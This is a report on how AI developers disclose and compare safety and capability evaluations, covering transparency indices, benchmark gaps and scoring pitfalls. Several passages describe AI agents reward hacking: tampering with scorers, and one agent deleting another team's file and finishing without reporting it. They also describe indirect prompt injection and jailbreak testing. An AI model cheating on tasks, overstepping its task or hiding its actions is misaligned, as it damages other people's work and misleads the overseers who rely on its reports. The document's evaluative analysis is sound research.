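Then the developer describes its elicitation. The 47.3% came from a standard setup. With extra scaffolding, more time and the best of five answers to each question, the model scored 63.7%. By the developer's own rule, it now has to do more testing, and a reader who saw only the first score would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The developer might object that a grader with the answer key chose the best of the five answers, which a novice could not do. That is a fair objection, and readers can weigh it only because the developer explained how it got the score. (All these figures come from the sample texts, though McCaslin and colleagues did not put them together in this way.)

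The score also depends on which version of the model the developer tested. If the safeguards were on, the low score might be due largely to refusals, and the claim would hold only until someone found a way past the safeguards.

Finally, suppose the developer did test people, giving ten novices the model and another ten only the internet. Three in the first group and two in the second completed the task. The difference is not statistically significant, so the developer could truthfully publish its original sentence. But a standard approximate 95% confidence interval for the model's effect on the completion rate runs from a drop of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 48. The trial was too small to rule out that the model helps novices a great deal, and readers would know this only if the developer published the number of participants.

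### Three reports from spring 2025

System cards left out many of these details. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven. None of the companies gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion.

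Reporting on individual tests was less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Each company included some details that the others left out, so all three could improve substantially by copying one another.

Reed and colleagues worked through one omission from each report:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (The comparison flatters Gemini on the virology test, because the humans had taken a harder version.)
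- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used its recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI released its report, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference.
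- Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were testing companies against their own idea of good reporting. They limited the effect of this by recording a reason for every judgement and inviting the companies to object. They had also picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

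The most damaging omission is not saying what would have changed the conclusion, because readers then can't tell whether the conclusion follows from the tests. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It gave results from four biology tests, and o3 matched or beat human experts on three of them, but OpenAI did not explain why o3 was still short of the threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities, but published results from only six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model in the same release as Opus 4, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests it based its conclusion on.

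The companies may have been right about all these models, and may have had good evidence they did not publish. Developers also argue that such decisions require overall judgement, not a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this. They ask only that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, and developers would remain free to change their minds.

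System cards have since become much longer, but Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's biological threshold in 2026 was the same one.

### Audit cards

Outside evaluators' reports need context as well. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary to go with each evaluation, either as a separate document or as a section of a system card. It has six parts:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
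- what they evaluated, and which changes to the model would make the results obsolete
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the developer or someone else chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

For each part, the evaluators also explain their choices, their assumptions and the limitations of their work.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how much of this they included, rating each item from 0 (missing) to 2 (thorough). Some reports came from developers and others from outsiders such as METR and AISI. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 on how they had tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

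The details readers most need to judge an evaluator's independence and access were the ones evaluators and developers reported least. Reporting also varied within a single company, and four Google DeepMind documents had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measure only how thoroughly a report covers each item, so an evaluator who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for the item on review.

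### How much companies disclose

The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how the company built its flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
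|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six |

Wan and colleagues changed both the questions and the companies in the latest edition, so the fall in scores doesn't by itself show that transparency collapsed. They introduced 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. They also made several indicators stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of its model's abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

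Four companies were new to the index, and all scored below the average. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. For the nine companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell only from about 55 to 49. Most of the 17-point drop therefore came from the change in which companies were scored, and the stricter questions may explain some of the rest.

Some companies also became less transparent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it did not publish a technical report for its Llama 4 models. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, and OpenAI's from 49 to 35. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked fell from 74% to 30%. But Writer's score rose from 56 to 72, and IBM's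 from 64 to 95, the highest in any edition.

A company's total score says little about dangerous capabilities, because an organisation chart earns the same one point as an evaluation of risks. The individual indicators are more useful here. Of the 13 companies in 2025:

- 12 published tests of their model's capabilities
- 5 named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks
- 4 tested for risks before release and published the results at release
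- 3 published evidence on how well their safeguards worked
- 2 published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests

Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between companies' reporting on capabilities and on risks to the companies' incentives. Good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help someone who later sues the company. The index covers models current in May 2025, including o3 and Claude 4, so it can't show whether the companies' 2026 reports are better.

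Disclosure about effects on society is even weaker. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from third parties. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation.

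The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Part of the difference in rigour probably comes from selection, because Reuel and colleagues included only peer-reviewed third-party papers but did not apply that filter to the developers' reports.

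Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the training cost or who moderated the content. In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that such disclosures often got low priority unless they helped to sell the product or satisfied a regulator. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to stay weakest on the facts that only developers can supply.

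### The costs of disclosure

Some details, such as a full transcript of a biology test, would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing test questions with the dangerous parts blacked out, which still shows readers how hard and how relevant the questions are. They suggest that developers give any details they can't publish at all to an independent body such as AISI, which would state publicly that it had checked them. Readers have to trust that body, so it needs the same independence as any other evaluator.

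Publishing a whole test can also make it useless, because future models may learn the answers in training. Publishing one representative question avoids most of this problem.

Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding some facts more than others. Google told the index researchers that its figures for training compute, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. That is plausible, but it would be much harder to argue that a rival could profit from knowing how many novices took part in a trial. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic used the same stock sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property to explain why it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators. Outsiders can't weigh such a general reason against the public's interest in a particular fact.

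IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business, but disclosing as much might still hurt OpenAI or Google. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it sells to businesses that ask for this kind of information. Rivals have less to gain from copying Granite than from copying the best models.

Disclosure can also discourage testing. A developer that tests thoroughly for dangers has more bad news to publish, and more to explain in court, than one that doesn't. A rule that covers only the results a developer has would reward developers that test less. A standard can avoid this by requiring every developer to address the same list of dangers and to disclose which ones it did not test for.

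The remaining worry is that companies will treat disclosure as box-ticking, and the index provides some evidence for it. The researchers gave companies sample answers in 2025, and almost all of IBM's disclosures copied the format. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the researchers, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into the form. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one.

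McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking for specific facts, such as what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone checked the answer key independently. They avoid asking whether a developer "described how the test was developed", which almost any paragraph would satisfy. Developers can answer many of the specific questions in a few sentences. Even if a company reports reluctantly that ten people took part in its trial, readers can see how little the trial can prove.

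## Why there is no shared set of safety benchmarks

Even if every developer described its tests in full, readers could not compare two models given different tests. Developers have largely avoided this problem for general ability. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), lists which of nine ability benchmarks developers reported for each of seven prominent models. They reported 36 of the 63 possible results. Almost all of them report results on tests such as GPQA (hard science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

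A second table shows which of the same models have results on nine responsible AI benchmarks. These test qualities such as safety, security, fairness and truthfulness, and include BBQ for social bias and SimpleQA for factual accuracy. Only five of the 63 combinations of model and benchmark have results. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two of the benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 is the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether jailbreaks can get harmful answers out of a model.

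A developer may have tested its model on a subject even if its cell is empty. Stanford HAI notes that the companies run their own evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests, but rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI also chose the nine benchmarks itself, so a developer that used a better test not on the list would still get an empty cell.

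The 2024 and 2025 editions found the same gap. In 2024 TruthfulQA was the most widely used responsible AI benchmark, but only three of the five developers surveyed had used it, according to Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess*. Meta had tested Llama 2 on three of the survey's five benchmarks, and Mistral had tested its 7B model on none. By 2026 TruthfulQA was no longer on the Index's list, so the set of benchmarks used to monitor the gap has also changed.

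### The system cards of September 2026

The models in the 2026 tables are now several generations old, but newer system cards show much the same pattern. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section on BBQ but none on StrongREJECT or on two other security tests from the Index's list, HarmBench and Cybench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, relies mostly on tests that OpenAI built. The two companies examined many of the same subjects in different ways:

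| Subject | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, graded against Anthropic's usage policy | Difficult cases based on real conversations, graded against OpenAI's safety policies |
| Suicide and self-harm | Share of simulated conversations in which the model responds appropriately throughout | Share of the model's messages in simulated conversations that break no policy |
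| False statements | Factual questions answered from memory, and MASK, a test of honesty under pressure | Conversations in which users had flagged factual errors |
| Staying within limits | An automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour | Tasks with a blocked action or a tempting shortcut |

As the second row shows, comparing the scores directly would be misleading. If a model gave ten replies in each conversation and exactly one broke the rules, it would score 90% on OpenAI's measure and 0% on Anthropic's.

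The cards do have some tests in common. Both report results on HealthBench, a public test of health advice, and on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI's version came from Gray Swan, the company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Good scores on both tests also help to sell a model, because customers who want to give an agent access to their email care about the success rate of these attacks, and HealthBench measures how useful the advice is as well as how safe.

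### Why developers have not settled on the same tests

Some qualities can't be measured the same way for every use. Stanford HAI points out that a measure of fairness that works for a hiring tool may not apply to medical diagnosis. An employer might reasonably check whether a tool recommends similar shares of equally qualified men and women. But a hospital that demanded equal rates of diagnosis for men and women would get wrong answers for any disease more common in one sex. Results also depend on who is using the model. On a Slovenian test of common sense, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect.

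Context matters much less for jailbreaks and refusals of dangerous requests, yet developers report those results unevenly too. The difficulty of defining fairness may explain the empty cells for BBQ, but not the ones for StrongREJECT.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Publishing a test can help attackers. It can also let future models learn the answers, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private. Governments also withhold their methods. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but was not releasing it publicly.

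A common test can still use secret questions. School examination boards keep each paper secret until the day of the exam, and every candidate sits the same one. A trusted organisation could likewise hold the questions, run every model on them and publish the scores without revealing any dangerous questions. It would have to overcome the problems of access and confidentiality that already complicate outside testing.

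Developers also design tests around their own rules. Anthropic checks whether its model's answers would help with something its usage policy prohibits, and OpenAI checks whether its model's answers and actions comply with its policies. Each company needs to know this about its own model. But if a company's rules are lax, its model could get an excellent score even though competitors would consider it unsafe.

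Many of these tests also start from the failures of one company's models. OpenAI built its "Production Benchmarks" around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. For one jailbreak test, it had AI models write attacks designed to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on that test than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the attacks targeted earlier models. The test is useful for checking whether OpenAI has fixed known weaknesses, but it would be a poor way to compare OpenAI with Google, since a Gemini model might do well only because the attacks weren't designed to defeat it.

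Some developers may choose to report the tests on which their models do well. Nestor Maslej, who edited the 2024 Index, told Axios that nobody knew why standardisation was lacking but that "some of it could be cherry-picking".

Safety tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI dropped two of its earlier prompt injection tests because they were saturated, meaning that nearly every new model got nearly full marks. Astra has now scored 99.99% on a third test, which measures whether a model obeys higher-priority instructions when a user tries to override them. Anthropic replaced its tests on online influence operations with 16 new scenarios, and it now counts partial help with a harmful campaign as a failure.

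Ability benchmarks also become outdated, yet developers still report many of the same ones. When customers and rivals start following a harder coding test, a developer that leaves it out looks as if it is hiding something. Few customers choose a model for its score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, so developers face much less pressure to report it. Publishers of popular rankings could create that pressure, but Stanford HAI finds that Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena mostly evaluate reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling.

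Competition, not an authority, made the common ability benchmarks common. Where competition is weak, someone has to choose the benchmarks, and nobody currently has the power to do so for the whole industry. Several countries now have AI safety institutes, but Stanford HAI observes that their goals differ. Britain and Israel emphasise security, while the EU's AI Office combines evaluation with enforcing the AI Act.

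An authority would also have to choose from weak tests. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan relays concerns from Elham Tabassi, a measurement specialist at Brookings and member of the Index's steering committee. Tabassi says most evaluation methods come from the physical world, where the thing being measured stays the same and behaves predictably, unlike a model that can recognise a test. Companies also increasingly link agents so that one agent's output becomes another's input, and errors can compound along the chain in ways that testing a single model would miss.

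The lack of commercial pressure and the lack of an authority probably matter most. The organisers of a shared set could leave fairness to specialised tests, keep the questions private and replace them regularly, but someone would need a reason to organise it and developers would need a reason to take part.

### Three attempts at a common yardstick

MLCommons, a benchmark consortium, created AILuminate to test how well AI systems resist prompts that could lead to dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and gives each system one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons tests some systems with external safety filters and others without, so the same grade doesn't mean that two systems are equally safe. In the results Stanford HAI describes, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received "Very Good" with filters,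 and Microsoft's much smaller Phi 4 received the same grade without them.

A separate AILuminate test measures how far safety falls when users try to jailbreak the model. Nearly every system did worse under attack, and some fell by a full grade or more. This is evidence that good behaviour in ordinary use is a poor guide to resistance to attack. But the test is still a trial version, and MLCommons identified the models only by number, so customers can't use the results to choose a model.

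HELM Safety, which researchers at Stanford run, combines five existing benchmarks:

- BBQ, for social bias
- SimpleSafetyTests, for self-harm and abuse
- HarmBench, for harassment and misinformation
- AnthropicRedTeam, for hostile conversations
- XSTest, for the balance between helpfulness and caution

XSTest is valuable because a model that refused everything would look very safe on most of the other benchmarks in the set. But most models released in 2024 and 2025 have average scores between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and Stanford HAI thinks the benchmarks may no longer be fine-grained enough to show meaningful differences. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that scored 1.0 on four of the tests and 0.5 on the fifth would average 0.90, the same as a model that scored 0.90 on all five.

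Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. The company's own researchers write the tests and run the models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work or by reaching its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

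*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. The share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. HELM Safety no longer shows differences nearly as large. The smaller gaps in Gray Swan's results are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place among the top few models could be partly luck.

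Models also rank differently from one test to another. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection. Not every model has been run on every test. In early December the tracker had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and it covered 54 models for biological and chemical safeguards but only 20 for cheating.

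Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips. It has published bad results about potential customers, which is a good sign of independence. But if the tracker became the industry's main standard, one private company would be choosing the questions, keeping them secret and marking the answers, so other organisations would need a way to check its work.

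### Tests that share a label

Two tests described as measuring the same thing can measure different things. The clearest example in the AI Index is hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false information. Stanford HAI reports results from two hallucination benchmarks and warns that their scales are not directly comparable.

The company Vectara runs the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model leaderboard. Each model summarises news articles, and the score is how often it introduces false information. The rates for the top 15 models ranged from 1.8% to 5.4%. Because the models are given the articles, the test measures whether they stay faithful to a source.

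AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The model has to answer from what it knows or say that it doesn't know. The hallucination rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it did not get right. Across 26 models, the rate ranged from 22% to 94%.

An experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2 had a hallucination rate of 5.3% on Vectara's test, while DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 82% on AA-Omniscience. Both figures can be right because the tests measure hallucination in different tasks. The first figure is more relevant to a law firm that wants documents summarized, and the second to a patient who asks a medical question without supplying any documents.

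Even within AA-Omniscience, a model with a low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily answer the most questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the three strongest overall results but a hallucination rate of 61%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%. Opus presumably answered more questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one than to decline. If a regulator set a limit on "hallucination" without specifying a test, the same model could be approved or rejected depending on which test was used.

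Tests for cheating also differ in what they measure. In its cyber evaluations, AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Another AI model checks the record of each run for violations, and because it may miss some, AISI treats the resulting rates as minimum estimates. Gray Swan's broader definition includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, which an agent can do without breaking any stated rule. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on different tasks, in which they could skip a verification step or work out the answer from stray information nearby. All three tests are reasonable, but a model's rate on one can't be used in place of its rate on another.

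### What a regulator cannot learn

Without a common set of tests, a regulator can't say which of two models is safer. In Anthropic's test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of prompts when it had no added instructions and 99.53% on Anthropic's website, where it receives extra safety instructions. OpenAI has its own figures for GPT-6 Astra, but the two system cards don't show how Astra would have done on Anthropic's prompts.

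A shared set of benchmarks would not always identify one best model. Stanford HAI describes a 2024 comparison in which Cecchini and colleagues gave 11 models the same three kinds of test. GPT-4 came first for accuracy and robustness, but Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic content. Mistral 7B was good on robustness and among the worst on toxicity. A regulator would still have to decide which quality matters most for a given use, but it would know how the model it chose did on the others.

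It is also hard to tell whether AI models are becoming safer over time. A developer can re-run its latest tests on its previous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives decent evidence about one company over a few months. Longer comparisons fail because the tests keep changing. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. The top models on Vectara's leaderboard had hallucination rates of 1.3% to 2.9% a year earlier, lower than the latest figures, but the leaderboard now covers a different set of models.

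Zweifel-Keegan notes that the Index relies on incident reports because so few benchmark results are available. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase is worrying, but it doesn't show that models became more dangerous, because more people were using AI and the count depends on what journalists notice, with a bias towards English-language media. A regulator would need repeated results from the same tests to distinguish changes in the models from changes in how much people use them.

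The lack of shared benchmarks is most serious when a rule depends on a threshold. A legislature might want to prohibit the release of any model that can manipulate people on a large scale, but someone would have to decide whether a particular model can. Anthropic ran a test of influence campaigns on a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with its own "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of real people. Those are sound reasons for doubt, but Anthropic had set the threshold, run the test, and decided how much the result counted. A regulator that disagreed would have had no accepted test to use instead.

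Writing a list of benchmarks into law would be a poor solution. A law passed in 2024 might well have named TruthfulQA, and developers would now be reporting scores on a test that even the AI Index no longer lists. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models for the named tests. A legislature would do better to have an organisation choose the tests, keep part of them hidden and replace them as they become less useful. The organisation would have to run the old and new versions on the same models before retiring the old one, so that scores can be compared over time.

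## Why reported scores are hard to compare and check

An official list of benchmarks would not by itself make developers' scores comparable. Suppose two developers report scores of 83% and 70% on the same coding tasks. The first let its model try each task five times and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked, while the second allowed only one attempt. With one attempt per task, the first model might have scored only 30%.

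### Attempts, tools and budgets

If a model solves a task 30% of the time, the chance that it fails five independent attempts in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 83%. In general, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success per attempt.

| Attempts per task | Model that succeeds 30% of the time | Model that succeeds 50% of the time |
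|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 51% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 97% |
| 10 | 97% | 99.9% |

The weaker model scores higher with five attempts than the stronger one does with two. Extra attempts also push both scores towards 100%, which hides the difference between the models.

These figures hold only if the model has the same chance of solving every task. A model can also average 30% by always solving the same 30 tasks out of 100 and never solving the others, in which case extra attempts don't raise its score. Readers therefore can't convert a best-of-five score into a single-attempt score unless the developer publishes results for each task.

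Both ways of counting are valid, but they suit different uses. The best of five is a reasonable measure of the danger from a hacker, who can try an attack many times and see whether it worked. The single-attempt score is the one that matters for a patient who asks a medical question once. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost of a success. At a 30% success rate, a success takes 3.3 attempts on average, so if each attempt costs $15, a success costs $50, which an attacker might gladly pay.

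The scaffold affects a score as much as the number of attempts does. On long tasks, a model can run out of room for text and lose track of what it has done. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the scaffold used "compaction", which preserves the relevant information as the record of the work gets longer. A developer that tested the same model without compaction would report a lower score.

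Token budgets have a similar effect. When AISI raised the token limit on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. In such cases, OpenAI recommends describing the score as a result for that budget rather than as the model's maximum performance.

Comparing models fairly requires a different setup from estimating how dangerous a model is. OpenAI recommends comparing two models on the same tasks, with the same scoring and budget, and with either a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen beforehand. To measure the most a model can do, an evaluator should instead use the strongest scaffold that a capable user would plausibly have. If a developer publishes only the second kind of score, it is still useful, but readers can't use it to rank the model against a rival's.

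OpenAI proposes comparing coding agents using an open-source scaffold such as its own Codex CLI. Rivals could reasonably object that OpenAI's models are likely to do best with OpenAI's tool. Running every model with several scaffolds would show any such advantage, but it would cost more.

### Which tasks count, and how many

Developers may also run different parts of the same benchmark. Suppose a model solves 330 of 500 tasks, or 66%. If its developer excludes 50 tasks that the model failed, the score rises to 73%. The developer may have a good reason, because wrong answer keys or missing files make some benchmark tasks impossible to solve. But the score is then not directly comparable with that of a rival that kept those 50 tasks.

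Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a solution. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete half the time. Its first result for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR counted only successes that involved no cheating. A developer that didn't read the records of its runs could have published the higher number in good faith. Refusals have the opposite effect, making scores understate what a model can do.

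Even with identical rules, a small benchmark can't distinguish between models of similar ability. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 66 of a separate sample of 100. The standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100), or about 6.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the second model's lead runs from about −7 to +19 points, so the results don't show which model is better. A six-point gap would be statistically significant only with about 500 tasks per model.

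Giving both models the same 100 tasks can help if the developers publish the result for each task. Suppose the second model solved all 60 tasks that the first solved, plus six more. If the models were equally capable, all six differences would favor the same model only about 3% of the time. But the second model could also have reached 66 by solving 23 tasks that the first failed and failing 17 that the first solved. The evidence that it is better would then again be too weak.

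Changing the mix of tasks in a test can shift scores substantially. In January 2026 METR revised its task suite and moved its tests to new software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to theirs therefore grew 2.4-fold and 3.6-fold, although none of the models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It re-ran models under the new setup so that scores within the new version can be compared fairly, but a reader who compared an old GPT-4 score with a new GPT-5 score would misjudge the gap.

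### Test questions in the training data

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions or answers during training, which evaluators call contamination. Suppose a model could solve half of a benchmark's 100 tasks on its own, but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100. It gets those 20 right and half of the other 80, for a score of 60%. An equally able model that had never seen the questions would score 50%.

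In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. In their example, models did significantly worse on newly written questions like those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably because they had learned some of the originals.

An agent that can browse the web may also find the answers during the test, and its score then measures how well it searches. In coding benchmarks, the project's own history sometimes contains the fix that a human programmer later made.

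To guard against leaked test questions, evaluators can ask a model to reproduce details of a task before it has seen them, keep some questions private, or put an unusual string of characters in the files so that developers can find and exclude them from training. None of these measures stops a slower kind of overfitting. If developers keep choosing training methods that raise their score on a popular benchmark, the methods come to suit that benchmark, even if no question leaks.

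### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate scores by reporting only the favorable ones. Suppose two models are equally good, and one developer compares them on ten independent benchmarks. At the one-sided 2.5% level, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" lead for the developer's own model by luck, so the chance of at least one such lead is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. With 30 benchmarks it is 53%. Real benchmarks overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat, but readers still learn very little from one advertised win if the developer leaves out the other results. A careful reader would demand stronger evidence from a developer that ran more tests, but can't do so without knowing how many it ran.

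The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. The method assumes that the matches are an unbiased sample.

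In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these matches, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. They identified the providers of the unnamed models in a sample of matches from early 2025, and counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

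To test how much a second entry helps, the researchers submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally well in internal tests. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. A company can still benefit from noise by entering enough models. A margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, and the highest of 27 independent scores is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean. If a company entered 27 identical models, the highest score would therefore be about 20 points above the models' true score.

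Picking the best version raises the score more if the versions differ in quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives inconsistent results, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Some of that gain is also legitimate. Developers have to choose among candidate versions, and users benefit if a company releases the best one. The bias comes from using the same votes to pick the winner and to report its score. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove most of the bias. That assumes the company releases the version it tested, but Arena's rules did not guarantee this, according to Singh and colleagues.

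Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer matches than its rivals. In December 2024, after Cohere asked about the differences, Arena published a policy promising consistent treatment, but the researchers continued to see disparities. They want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Both rules would take little effort to adopt and would work just as well for safety tests.

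### Scores that measure something else

Two developers could avoid all these problems and still report scores that mean little, because the test may have low construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim it measures. A driving test with only written questions would produce comparable scores, but they would be a poor guide to who can drive.

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of this problem. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences for language model benchmarks. An AI model screened the results, and 29 experts then selected and examined 445 benchmarks. For each one, the experts recorded what its designers wanted to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

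About 78% of the papers defined the quality they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Tests of alignment often had this weakness because they measure qualities, such as "harmlessness", that people define in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% reported the uncertainty in their scores or used a statistical test to compare models, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

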